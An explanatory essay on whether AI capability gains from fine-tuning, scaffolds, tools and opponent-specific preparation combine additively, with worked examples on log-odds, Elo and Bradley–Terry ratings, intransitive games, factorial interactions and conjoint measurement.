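# Do gains from fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and preparation add up on AI rating scales?

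## What it means for advantages to add up on a rating scale

An AI system's performance depends on its trained model and on what people do with that model afterwards. A developer can train the model further on a narrow set of examples, connect it to a search engine, run it inside a program that lets it work in repeated steps, or prepare it for a particular opponent or exam. Researchers usually measure these improvements one at a time and express each as a gain on some scale, such as Elo points, percentage points on a benchmark, or the length of task the system can handle.

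Suppose an evaluator knows that a better agent program raises a model's success rate from 20% to 35%, and that fine-tuning raises it from 20% to 40%. Nobody has yet run the system with both, so the evaluator has to estimate their combined effect. This problem arises whenever someone tests a model before release and has to guess how much stronger other people will make it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) analysed fourteen such techniques but left open how much improvement they provide in combination.

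### Four ways to make a system stronger

Fine-tuning is further training after the large initial training run, usually on far less data. For example, InstructGPT's developers took a finished language model and trained it on examples of people following instructions. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator. A scaffold, which some sources call a "harness", is the program around a model that gives it tools, prompts, memory and a loop of actions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists ReAct, Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds METR chooses from. Opponent-specific preparation is training or planning aimed at one known opponent or test. A chess player who spends a week studying the opening that their next opponent always plays may be no stronger against anyone else.

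These kinds overlap in practice. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, can call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, but only because its developers fine-tuned it to do so. Davidson and colleagues report that it outperformed GPT-3, a model trained with about 20 times as much computation, on benchmarks of facts, arithmetic and dates. Presumably neither the fine-tuning nor the tools would have helped much alone, since the model needs both the tools and the training to call them. This is an extreme case of an interaction, where the size of one gain depends on whether another is present. Gains are additive when they don't interact, so that their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

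### Log-odds and Elo points

Adding gains requires a unit, and log-odds provide one. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a 50% chance, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The logarithm also stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 95.3% to 98.2% is one unit of log-odds, the same as a step from 50% to 73%.

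Elo-type ratings use this unit in disguise. Arpad Elo devised his system for chess, and it gives every player one number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* notes that this probability can also be read as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / 2.303, or about 174 Elo points. Elo built his system on the normal distribution. The logistic curve in the formula above is the version widely used today, according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026). The corresponding statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the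 players' ratings together from a table of results.

*ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI models design robots that push each other off a platform in a physics simulator. It gives GPT-6 Astra's robot a rating of 1539 and Claude Fable 5.1's robot a rating of 1310. The 229-point gap is 1.32 units of log-odds, or odds of about 3.7 to 1, and predicts that GPT-6 Astra's robot will take 79% of the points in their matches.

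### Tasks, human hours and training computation

Most AI evaluations use tasks rather than opponents, and an item response model applies the same idea by treating each task as an opponent. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits two richer versions. One gives each task its own slope, because some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. The other includes both the slope and a floor for lucky guesses.

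In the Rasch model, a system with higher ability has a better chance on every task. Real systems don't always follow this pattern. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two language models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One did better on the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction. A single ability number doesn't show that difference, or which tasks a gain came from.

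METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, rather than on an abstract scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then estimated the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes in the estimate that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) quote in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Kwa and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model together with its scaffold, so changing the scaffold can change the horizon even if the model stays the same. People usually state gains on this scale as multiples, such as a doubling of the horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's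 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training computation. To calculate it, researchers measure a model's performance with and without the improvement, estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that reached the higher score unaided, and divide that amount by the computation actually used. A result of 5 means that the improvement raised the benchmark score as much as five times the training computation would. These gains are also factors, so the simple expectation is that they multiply, and gains of 5 and 4 would give 20. Davidson and colleagues warn that improvements and model size may compound in more complicated ways. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small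 ones.

### A chain of players and the parts of one player

People who say that Elo gains "add up" may mean either of two quite different things.

One kind of additivity applies along a chain of players. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 150, then A leads C by 250. In the ArtifactArena ratings, GPT-6 Astra's robot leads Claude Fable 5.1's by 229 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's leads Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 87. The rating model therefore implies that GPT-6 Astra's robot leads Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 316 points. That lead corresponds to odds of about 6.2 to 1, the product of the odds for the two smaller leads (3.7 and 1.65). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along any such chain, and shows that the condition is enough to derive the whole model. *On the Limitations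 of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) writes it as a sum: the log-odds of A against B plus the log-odds of B against C equal the log-odds of A against C. Games with a rock-paper-scissors element break this rule, but a rating system of this type must assume it.

The other is additivity within one player, the claim that a system's rating is the sum of separate parts for the model, the scaffold and the tools, so that a scaffold worth 130 points to one model is worth 130 points to any other. The Elo formula does not require this. It treats each combination as a separate player and includes no terms for the player's components.

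Suppose the bare model is rated 1000, the model with a scaffold 1130, the fine-tuned model 1170, and the fine-tuned model with the scaffold 1250. The full system leads the bare model by 250 points, and the steps between them sum to 250 in either order. Fine-tuning first gives 170 plus 80, and adding the scaffold first gives 130 plus 120. But the gains measured separately on the bare model don't sum to 250, because the scaffold adds 130 points to the bare model and only 80 to the fine-tuned one. An evaluator who summed those separate gains would have predicted a rating of 1300 for the full system.

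The two claims are easy to confuse because gains measured in sequence always add up. A paper may start with a bare model, add fine-tuning, then add a scaffold, and report the rise at each step. Those rises must sum to the total, however the additions interact, because each step starts where the last one ended. If each gain instead comes from a separate comparison with the same baseline, their sum is a prediction of the total, and it can be wrong.

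Additivity within a player is something a statistician can put into the model by hand. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, do this for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In their version each player consists of several subsystems, each subsystem has its own coefficient, and the log-odds of winning are the sum of one side's coefficients minus the sum of the other's. A related project, Agent Arena, used the method to rank models, tools and frameworks jointly. The resulting score for a framework is an average over the models it happened to run with. It predicts a new pairing well only if the additive assumption roughly holds. (Their article also describes multiplying coefficients by 400 for display. Applied to natural log-odds, that would make one unit worth 400 points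 and not 174, so point gains from different leaderboards need a check on the conversion before anyone compares them.)

ArtifactArena gives some reason to doubt that a harness adds a fixed amount to every model's rating. If it did, the same harness would come out best for all of them. Tiwary and colleagues ran 21 models under three harnesses. The harness that fed match results back to the model over ten rounds of redesign gave the highest rating for 15 of them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under a plainer harness that collected ten independent designs without feedback. Luck may explain part of this. Each robot was the best of only three runs, so a model that happened to produce one excellent design without feedback could appear to do better under the plainer harness. Replaying the matches hardly changed the ranking, but the replays used the same robots, so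 they can't rule out this kind of luck.

### A worked example

The evaluator's baseline system succeeds on 20% of tasks, which rises to 35% with the scaffold alone and 40% with fine-tuning alone. The simplest forecast for using both adds the scaffold's 15 percentage points and fine-tuning's 20 to the baseline, giving 55%.

Adding log-odds gives a different figure. The baseline is −1.39. The scaffold raises it to −0.62, a gain of 0.77, and fine-tuning raises it to −0.41, a gain of 0.98. Both gains together bring the system to 0.36, or 59%. In Elo terms, the scaffold adds 133 points and fine-tuning adds 170. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The baseline's odds are 0.25, the scaffold multiplies them by 2.15 and fine-tuning by 2.67, and the product is 1.44, or 59%.

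To find out which forecast is closer, someone has to run the fourth combination. An experiment that tests the combinations as well as the single changes is a factorial experiment. Medical statisticians have a standard measure for it, which *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out: take the success rate with both treatments, subtract the rate with each one alone, and add back the rate with neither. Zero means that percentage points add. For log-odds one compares the odds ratio of the combination with the product of the two separate odds ratios. Here is how several possible results would count:

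| Success rate with both | Compared with adding percentage points (55%) | Compared with adding log-odds (59%) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | less than additive, by 17 percentage points | less than additive, by 148 Elo points |
| 50% | less than additive, by 5 percentage points | less than additive, by 63 Elo points |
| 57% | more than additive, by 2 percentage points | less than additive, by 14 Elo points |
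| 65% | more than additive, by 10 percentage points | more than additive, by 45 Elo points |

At 57%, whether the gains add up depends on the scale, and both answers are valid. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. The result of 38% is more serious because it is below the 40% that fine-tuning reaches alone. The scaffold that helped the original model harms the fine-tuned one.

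The percentage forecast has a concrete meaning if a system either always or never solves each task. For example, out of 100 tasks, the baseline might solve 20, the scaffold might unlock 15 more, and fine-tuning might unlock 20 more. If the scaffold and fine-tuning unlock entirely different tasks, and no task needs both changes, the combined system solves exactly 55. If fine-tuning already unlocks everything that the scaffold does, the total stays at 40. Tasks that need both changes raise the total. Real systems fall somewhere between this all-or-nothing case and the smooth curve behind log-odds. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

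Small experiments will not distinguish between the forecasts of 55% and 59%. With 100 independent trials in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on the interaction is about ±18 percentage points. With 1,000 trials in each, it is still about ±6, which is larger than the 4-point gap between the forecasts. Running the same tasks in all four conditions reduces the margin of error. A large overlap between the advantages, or a combination that hurts performance, would be detectable with far fewer trials.

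Often one of the four measurements is missing. Davidson and colleagues report a compute-equivalent gain above 67 on mathematics benchmarks from fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, and a gain above 2,000 from the same fine-tuning plus a majority vote over many answers. They list no figure for the majority vote without the fine-tuning. The vote evidently helped the fine-tuned model a great deal, but we can't tell from those two numbers whether it would have helped the original model as much.

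## What Elo-type ratings assume about chains of opponents

A gain in Elo points doesn't name an opponent. If a scaffold is worth 130 points, the rating formula predicts that the system's odds of winning rise by the same factor, about 2.1, against everyone it might play. This can only be right if log-odds add along every chain of players i, j and k:

logit P(i beats j) + logit P(j beats k) = logit P(i beats k)

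Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that a set of ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly if and only if this equation holds for every three players. Language model leaderboards depend on the same assumption. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that LMArena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley–Terry model and rescales the result to Elo's range.

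### Additive, transitive and cyclic games

A game is additive if the equation above holds for all its players. It is transitive if it meets a much weaker condition: whenever i beats j more than half the time and j beats k more than half the time, i beats k more than half the time. It is cyclic if the players can be arranged in a circle so that each one usually beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although paper always beats rock.

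A game can be transitive without being additive, although every additive game is transitive because two positive log-odds have a positive sum. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, and A is the best player. If the game were additive, A's odds against C would be the product of the odds for the other two pairings, 1.22 × 1.08 = 1.32, and A would beat C about 57% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 49 Elo points, whereas a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of 382.

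Results like these can arise when more than one quality decides a contest. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) imagine buyers choosing between pairs of cars from a set of four, numbered 1 to 4, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre of fuel. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they choose mostly by comfort, which ranks the cars in the same order. Buyers then prefer car 1 to car 2 6 times out of 8, car 3 to car 4 5 times out of 8, car 1 to car 3 7 times out of 8, and car 2 to car 4 every time.

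Ratings that give each car a single number can't produce this pattern. If the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4, then the gap between cars 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but here it is smaller. Replacing the logistic curve with another doesn't help, because the argument uses only the order of the gaps. Shah and colleagues proved that for any number of items from four upwards, there are tables like this that have a consistent ranking but are fitted badly by every model that gives each item a single number.

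Real programs can also form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, all Go programs. An AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of their games. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

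This cycle matters for anyone who wants to measure how much a component adds to a program's strength. The value network appears more useful in direct matches, but the policy network is better by a wide margin against Zen. Programs trained specifically to exploit one strong Go program are a more extreme case of this dependence on the opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues split any table of log-odds into a part that ratings can explain and a remainder, which they call the cyclic component. This component can be large even when the players don't form a cycle, as with Lanctot and colleagues' three players. Balduzzi and colleagues' extended rating, multidimensional Elo, keeps the ordinary rating and adds a few numbers per player to approximate the remainder. With two additional numbers per player, it correctly predicted the winner in all three Go pairings.

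### A transitive game that Elo ranks wrongly

Elo puts the players in the right order in the example with A, B and C, but Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of transitive games in which it may not. Player 1 has a small edge over both of the others, while player 2 has a large edge over player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 60% of the time against each opponent, and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put player 2 about 25 points above player 1. These ratings predict that player 1 will win 46% of games against player 2, when the true figure is 60%.

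*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) explains why this happens. It proves that when opponents are drawn evenly from the pool, Elo ends up ranking players by average win rate. Player 1 averages 60% and player 2 averages 65%, so Elo ranks player 2 higher. This problem doesn't arise with A, B and C because the better player in each pair also does at least as well against everyone else. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is enough for average win rates to put players in the right order.

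It's debatable whether the Elo ranking is wrong here. Player 2 wins more games in a round-robin tournament, so the ranking correctly predicts which player will do best against this pool, though it wrongly predicts who would win a match between players 1 and 2. If only the order matters, the rating model isn't necessary. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that counting wins recovers the ranking by average win rate, without assuming anything about how the win rates relate to each other, and needs close to the minimum amount of data.

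### A rating with two numbers

Bertrand and colleagues address this by giving each player two numbers instead of one. They start from the table of win rates and replace each entry with its log-odds, so the entry for i against j is always the negative of the entry for j against i.

A standard theorem of linear algebra says that any such table is a sum of simple tables. Each simple table gives every player a pair of numbers, say a and v, and its entry for i against j is:

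a_i v_j − v_i a_j

Bertrand and colleagues call a game with just one such table a disc game. If every v equals 1, the entry reduces to a_i − a_j, which is ordinary Elo. If each player is plotted as a point with coordinates a and v, the game is cyclic when the points surround the origin and transitive when the origin lies outside them. Bertrand and colleagues proved that every disc game is one or the other, apart from borderline cases, and that at most one of the simple tables in the sum can be transitive.

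The method keeps the largest of the simple tables. If that one is transitive, it's possible to turn the axes so that every v is positive. Dividing a by v then gives a new number, u, and the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = σ(v_i v_j (u_i − u_j))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Each player has a strength u, and the player with the higher u is the favourite. Each player also has a number v, which measures how consistently they beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones.

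This formula can reproduce the results of A, B and C. If A and C both have a consistency of 1, then C's strength can be 0, B's 0.63 and A's 2.20, with a consistency of only 0.13 for B. B's games are close to coin flips whoever the opponent is, which is why two narrow results involving B say so little about A against C. (Two numbers per player can fit any three-player table exactly, so this illustrates the formula and doesn't test it. With four or more players the formula can fail.)

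If a scaffold changes a system's consistency, the number of points it adds depends on the opponent. Majority voting could have this effect. Suppose a system answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and a harder one 30% of the time. If it takes the majority of three independent answers, it is right 78% of the time on the first question and 22% on the second. If each question is treated as an opponent, voting adds 77 Elo points against the easier question and subtracts 77 against the harder one.

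Consistency also gives a simple way for two gains to interact. Suppose a model has a strength and a consistency of 1. Fine-tuning raises its strength to 1.5, and a scaffold raises its consistency to 1.5. The table shows the change in Elo points against three opponents, each with a consistency of 1:

| Opponent's strength | Fine-tuning alone | Scaffold alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
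| 0 (weaker) | +87 | +87 | +174 | +217 |
| 1 (equal) | +87 | 0 | +87 | +130 |
| 2 (stronger) | +87 | −87 | 0 | +43 |

Whether the scaffold helps, does nothing or hurts depends on the opponent. In every row, fine-tuning and the scaffold together add 43 points more than the sum of their separate gains, because the scaffold multiplies the half unit of strength that fine-tuning added. A rating with one fixed term for the model and another for the scaffold couldn't represent either effect. Bertrand and colleagues rated whole players and did not look at scaffolds, so experiments are needed to find out whether real scaffolds change v much.

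### Tests on game tables, chess and StarCraft II

Bertrand and colleagues first tested their disc method against Elo on artificial games that blended a purely additive game with a purely cyclic one. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well each method predicted them. Both methods were almost perfect on the purely additive game, but on the purely cyclic one, Elo's typical error (root mean squared error) was 28 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for the disc method.

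For blends with equal parts of each game, Elo's typical error was 19 percentage points and the disc method's was 18, so the second number per player barely reduced the error. Keeping two of the simple tables, which means four numbers per player, reduced it to 5 points.

Bertrand and colleagues then tested the methods on a published collection of tables for games such as Go, StarCraft II, Blotto and a small version of poker, mostly played by computer programs. On average, the disc method predicted hidden results better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer parameters than multidimensional Elo. It gained most on games that experts consider cyclic, such as Blotto and poker. On Connect Four and a small version of Quoridor, adding more numbers didn't improve the predictions, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

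The data on human players covered more than 4.7 million chess games among over 40,000 strong players on Lichess, and more than 1.7 million StarCraft II games among about 20,000 players. Most pairs of players had never met, so the analysis included only pairs with many games. When each pair had more than 80 games, every chess player had a positive v, so chess was fully transitive by this method. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess even when each pair had more than 200 games.

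The improvement in predictions for StarCraft II was modest. The second number made the model overfit, so Bertrand and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulled every v towards 1, which brought the model closer to ordinary Elo. They suggest that the noisy and incomplete records may be the cause. The evidence for the two-number rating is therefore strongest where accurate measurements already exist for nearly every pairing, so there is less need for a rating to fill the gaps.

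### How the pool changes the ratings

If a game is additive, who plays whom doesn't affect the players' long-run ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that if a game is not additive, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings. Each schedule still leads to a single set of final ratings, as long as it connects all the players.

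Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, and it is easy to apply to A, B and C. Here are the ratings that Elo would settle on under four schedules, with the same win rates throughout:

| Matches played | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A–B and A–C only | 35 | 347 | 382 |
| A–C and B–C only | 368 | 14 | 382 |
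| All three, equally often | 122 | 99 | 221 |

B's lead over C ranges from 14 to 347 points, although B beats C 52% of the time in every case. The order of the players stays the same in these examples, but Tang and colleagues show that an uneven schedule can change it too, even in games with strong stochastic transitivity.

Adding copies of a player has a similar effect, because it increases the share of games against that player. When Lanctot and colleagues put ten copies of B in the pool, A's lead over C fell to 98 points and its predicted win rate against C fell to about 63%, compared with a true rate of 90%. The near-even games with B outweighed the one result that showed how far apart A and C were.

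In a cyclic game, adding a copy of one player can create a rating gap between two others who were rated equally. Balduzzi and colleagues consider three players with the same rating, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. If a copy of C joins, B gains an opponent it beats and A gains one it loses to. Fitted Elo ratings would then put B about 180 points above A, even though A still beats B in nearly every game.

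Near-copies are common on AI leaderboards. Competitions that enter each model under several harnesses, as ArtifactArena does, add them by design. Near-duplicate prompts can skew ratings just as near-duplicate players can. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that added more and more near-duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The Elo ratings became steadily more skewed, while ratings based on a game-theoretic equilibrium were much less affected, even with 1,000 such prompts.

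Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an equilibrium method of this type, called Nash averaging. It scores each player against a mixture of opponents that no other mixture can beat on average. If a player is copied, the copies share the weight that the original would have had. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can ignore most of the available tasks and can be highly sensitive to which agents are included.

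A scaffold's measured gain, such as "+130 points", depends on the pool of opponents and the schedule of matches, so two leaderboards could report different gains for the same scaffold without either being wrong.

### Why Elo often predicts well anyway

Tang and colleagues provide the best defence of Elo, although they reject the Bradley–Terry model it assumes. The model failed their tests on all eight sets of results: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, Hearthstone decks and votes from Chatbot Arena. They then compared how well different systems predicted the next game. In seven of the eight sets, the best predictions came from Elo or a close relative, Glicko or TrueSkill, which also rate each player's skill with a single number. For Hearthstone, a system with eight numbers per player did better.

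Their explanation is that a prediction can go wrong because the model is too simple to describe the game or because there are too few games to estimate its parameters. Using more numbers per player reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. In the six sets of results from human players, the average player had between 39 and 201 games, which isn't many for estimating eight numbers. In simulations with plenty of games per player, the more complex systems predicted results better than Elo when the game wasn't additive.

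A shortage of data can't fully explain why the eight-number system did no better than Elo even on Chatbot Arena, where the average model had about 23,000 votes. A more likely reason is that the votes are close to additive. Tang and colleagues' usual test found no departure from the Bradley–Terry model in the Arena data, though a different version of the test did. Most of the votes were also hard to predict. Elo's average loss was 0.661, compared with 0.693 for guessing 50% every time, so the typical pair of models was fairly evenly matched.

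Elo tends to be most reliable between evenly matched players. In the two-number formula, if u_i and u_j are nearly equal, the predicted log-odds are close to zero however consistent the players are. A simple game that Hamilton and colleagues use shows how the error grows with the gap between players. Three players choose only between rock and scissors, and a coin decides any tie. If they choose rock 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, each beats the next 55% of the time. The chain then predicts that the first beats the last 59.9% of the time, close to the true figure of 60%. But if they choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the chain predicts 84.5%, while the true figure is 90%. In Elo points, the two steps add up to 294, while the gap from direct matches between the first and last players would be 382.

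Small gains measured against close rivals are therefore more reliable than large ones. When a scaffold raises a system's rating by several hundred points, the old and new versions will usually have been compared with different groups of opponents, each rated close to the version it faced. The reported gain then depends on a chain of comparisons linking the two groups, and the simplest way to check it is to play the two versions against each other.

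## When an interaction belongs to the systems and when to the scale

Fixing the opponents and the match schedule determines the size of a single gain in Elo points, but whether two gains add up can still depend on the scale, as it does for the combined result of 57% in the worked example.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while going at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so they are equal in speed but not in time saved, and both descriptions are correct.

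The choice of scale can reverse a scientific conclusion. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7 and asbestos alone by 10.2. People with both exposures would have 30.9 times the normal risk if the extra risks added, and 221.3 times if the risks multiplied. The study's estimate was 43.1, far below the multiplicative forecast and slightly above the additive one, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

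When both factors raise the risk, with risk ratios a and b, the multiplicative forecast ab exceeds the additive forecast a + b − 1 by (a − 1)(b − 1), which is always positive. Effects that multiply are therefore more than additive, and effects that add are less than multiplicative, as *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

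Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrates this problem with an imagined memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further in the second condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster there, because recall is only a sign of the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. Forgetting is faster in the second condition with two of them, equally fast in both conditions with another, and faster in the first condition with the last. Evaluators who treat a benchmark score as a sign of underlying ability face the same difficulty.

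A scale preserves order if it always gives a higher success rate a higher number. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving scale makes the gains add. For example, the evaluator's baseline system succeeds on 20% of tasks, rising to 35% with a scaffold alone and 40% with fine-tuning alone. If the two together reach 41%, a scale that assigns 0 to 20%, 1 to 35%, 2 to 40% and 3 to 41% makes the gains add. If they reach 99% instead, assigning 3 to 99% also works. The interaction is removable whenever the combined result is above 40%.

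No order-preserving change of scale can remove a crossover interaction, in which a change helps in one condition and hurts in another. If a scaffold raises the original model's score from 20% to 35% but lowers the fine-tuned model's from 40% to 38%, its effect is positive for the first and negative for the second on every such scale. The gains would be additive only if the two effects were equal.

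In a large British study cited by Berrington de González and Cox, one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt to reason about reachable goals raised the accuracy of one small model by 7.2 percentage points and lowered that of a larger one by 2.3. The drop could be due to chance, as the test had only 390 questions.

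Some cases fall in between because one improvement has no effect in one condition. If the scaffold leaves the original model at exactly 20% but raises the fine-tuned one from 40% to 55%, no order-preserving scale can make its effects on the two models equal. But if the scaffold truly raises the original model's score by even a tenth of a percentage point, the interaction becomes removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions "borderline nonremovable", because showing that they are nonremovable requires proving that an effect is exactly zero.

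A statistically significant interaction may not survive a change of scale. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations with a significant interaction that disappears when the outcome is replaced by its logarithm. Of the 66 significant interactions from two-by-two designs in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four as crossovers.

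Partial knowledge of the curve can still help. Loftus points out that if success flattens off as ability rises, gains that add in success rate must be more than additive in ability. The logistic curve flattens above 50%. If either of two improvements raises a system from 60% to 75% and both together raise it to 90%, the gains add exactly in percentage points, but adding them in log-odds would predict only 86%. Below 50% the curve steepens, so gains that add in success rate are less than additive in ability. If either improvement raises a system from 10% to 20% and both together raise it to 30%, the gains again add in percentage points, but adding them in log-odds would predict 36%.

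### Conjoint measurement

With only two models, each tested with and without one scaffold, only a crossover or an exact tie rules out every additive scale. A larger table allows a stricter test. In *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when the order of the results in a table is enough to justify an additive scale. For AI, the test is whether each model and each scaffold can be given a number so that their sums put the combinations in the observed order.

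One condition is independence. The models must rank in the same order under every scaffold, and the scaffolds must rank in the same order for every model, which rules out crossovers. Another is double cancellation, which Loftus illustrates with two invented tables that differ in a single entry. Suppose his numbers are the success rates of three models with three scaffolds:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
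|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middle model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Weak model | 10% | 35% | 40% in one table, 55% in the other |

The strong model with scaffold B beats the middle model with scaffold C, by 70% to 65%. If the gains add on some scale, the step from the middle to the strong model must be larger than the step from B to C. The middle model with A also beats the weak model with B, by 45% to 35%, so the step from the weak to the middle model must be larger than the step from A to B. The step from the weak to the strong model must then be larger than the step from A to C, so the strong model with scaffold A, at 50%, should beat the weak model with scaffold C.

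An additive scale exists if the weak model with C scores 40%. If the models get 0, 4 and 6 points and the scaffolds get 0, 2 and 3, the nine sums fall in the same order as the nine success rates. This scale differs from log-odds, on which scaffold C adds 2.2 units to the strong model and only 0.8 to the middle one. If the weak model with C scores 55%, no additive scale exists, even though the models rank in the same order under every scaffold and no scaffold lowers a model's success rate.

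An experiment can therefore find an interaction that belongs to the systems without finding a reversal. It needs at least three versions of each component, and the number of checks grows quickly with the number of versions. A table of 21 models and three harnesses, the size of ArtifactArena's, contains 1,330 sets of three models to check. But the theory assumes exact results, and with noisy ratings some of those checks would probably fail by chance.

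### Two skills or two routes

Knowing how a task works can narrow the choice of scale before anyone tests the improvements together. Suppose a task needs two skills, and each is available half the time, independently of the other, so the system succeeds 25% of the time. Making either skill available 90% of the time raises success to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and doing so for both raises it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

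Adding percentage points would predict a 65% success rate with both improvements, and adding log-odds would predict about 67%. Both predictions are too low. Each improvement multiplies the success rate by 1.8 whether or not the other is present, so the gains add in log-probability, the logarithm of the success rate. Each improvement adds 156 Elo points alone but 287 after the other.

Now suppose there are two routes to success, such as two ways into a computer network, and either is enough. Each works 10% of the time, again independently. The system fails 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it succeeds 19% of the time. Raising one route to 50% cuts the failure rate to 45%, for 55% success, and raising both cuts it to 25%, for 75% success. Each improvement multiplies the failure rate by about 0.56, so the gains add on the logarithm of the failure rate. Adding percentage points would predict 91%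 success and adding log-odds would predict 86%, so this time both predictions are too high.

Educational statisticians have a similar distinction. In a compensatory item response model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, because the skills sum before the logistic curve turns them into a probability. In a non-compensatory model, each skill has its own probability and the model multiplies them. As an example of a task that needs both skills, *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) gives the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a student can solve only by knowing both fractions and equations. With θ for ability and b or d for difficulty, the two models are:

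Compensatory: P(success) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Non-compensatory: P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

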